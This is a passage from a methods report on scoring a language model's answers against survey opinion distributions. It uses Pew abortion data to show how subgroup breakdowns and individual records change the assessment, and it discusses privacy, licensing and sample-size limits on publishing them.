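| Average score for people giving each answer, in the same order | 0.40, 0.65, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 |

The rest of the report shows that random answers would have scored far higher than the model's 0.81, which sounds respectable on its own. This is because the model's answers cluster near the middle, unlike people's. The report also shows that the model least resembles the 28% of Americans who feel most strongly that an embryo is a person with rights. Most of the uncertainty in the score comes from asking the model only 100 times. The survey's sampling error adds only about 0.01, so asking the model more often would narrow the interval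 cheaply.

The report still lacks scores for subgroups because Pew's report doesn't break down all five answers by party. Pew's report does give a party breakdown for a simpler question in the same survey, whether abortion should be legal in all or most cases, and Pew Research Center's *Public Opinion on Abortion* gives the shares for many groups. The table leaves out people who didn't answer and compares the rest with a model that answers "legal" 61% of the time.

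| Group | Share saying "legal" | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 61% | 0 points |
| Men | 56% | 5 points |
| Women | 65% | 4 points |
| Republicans and leaners | 36% | 25 points |
| Democrats and leaners | 85% | 24 points |
| White evangelical Protestants | 24% | 37 points |
| Religiously unaffiliated people | 84% | 23 points |

The model matches the country perfectly and comes close to both men and women, but it is far from both parties. A report that covered only sex would make the model look accurate for everyone, so the subgroups have to include the ones that divide people on the question. Researchers should choose them from the survey data before they score any model, so that they can't pick the groups that make a model look good or bad. Opinion also varies within a party, as only 26% of conservative Republicans say abortion should be legal, compared with 53% of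 moderate and liberal Republicans.

### Reasons for publishing only aggregates

Privacy is the best reason to withhold individual records. A record that lists someone's state, age, religion and education can identify them even without a name. Pew interviewed 310 people in Iowa for its 2023–24 survey of religion. Someone who knew that an elderly Muslim neighbour was among them might be able to find the neighbour's record and learn their views on abortion.

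Pollsters can reduce this risk by replacing exact ages with age bands and states with regions, or by giving the detailed file only to researchers who agree to protect it. But broader categories hide differences between groups. Cross-tabulations carry some of the same risk, because a cell with only one person reveals that person's answers. Pollsters can merge or leave out small cells, but they must also check that nobody can recover them by subtracting one published table from another.

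Sample sizes, margins of error and measures of spread reveal nothing about any one person, so privacy is not a reason to withhold them. A chart of how many respondents received each alignment score is also fairly safe to publish if it covers a large group and includes no personal details.

Licences can also be an obstacle, since permission to analyse a survey file doesn't necessarily include permission to republish it or train a model on it. Researchers who score models can get around this by publishing their code and telling readers where to get the survey. The Ghent researchers published their code, so anyone with the European Social Survey file can repeat the analysis and try other groups. That file, released in 2025, is among the most recent with individual records from many countries.

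Pew also releases individual records for much of its research, but only after a delay. The first entry in its list of science datasets, *American Trends Panel Wave 158*, contains interviews from October 2024. Downloading the records requires a free account. Pew offers them for secondary analysis, which covers scoring a model against each respondent, but anyone who wants to copy them into a public benchmark should check the terms first. Because of the delay, recent Pew surveys may be available only as percentages. The March 2026 abortion report, for example, came with the questionnaire, the percentages and a detailed description of the methods.

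Small samples are a weaker reason for leaving out subgroups, because a pollster can publish an imprecise figure with its margin of error. Pew does this for abortion views in every state. In Nebraska, 51% of 329 respondents said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 49% said it should be illegal, with a margin of error of 7.0 points. Pew lists Nebraska among 15 states where neither side is clearly larger. Readers who saw only the percentages might have concluded that Nebraska had a narrow majority for legal abortion. For still smaller groups, the pollster can combine categories or use multilevel regression.

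Pollsters have to spend money to check and document a file of individual records, but using those records adds almost nothing to the cost of scoring models. The Ghent researchers put 53 questions, counting variants, to ten models 20 times each, so they needed about 10,600 answers. They would have needed the same number to compare the models with national percentages. Comparing those answers with the responses of 50,116 people takes simple arithmetic and no further model queries. Using individual records becomes expensive only if researchers ask a model to imitate every respondent separately.

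### When is a group average enough?

A group average is enough if the conclusion doesn't depend on how opinions are distributed within the group. This is true of a referendum forecast and of a claim that national opinion has changed. For example, Pew's totals are enough to show that support for legal abortion fell from 63% in 2024 to 60% in 2026. But explaining the change requires a breakdown. According to Hartig and colleagues, the fall occurred entirely among Republicans and people who lean Republican, whose support dropped from 41% to 36%.

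The group figure also works well when nearly everyone agrees. If 95% of people choose the same answer, a model that gives this answer matches 95% of them, and no subgroup larger than a tenth of the population can have a majority against it. But readers can't know that a group is this united unless the report gives the shares or a measure of spread. A low Wasserstein score for a group is also informative without further detail, because pooling can't have lowered it. Researchers can use group scores to rule out poor models before examining the rest more closely.
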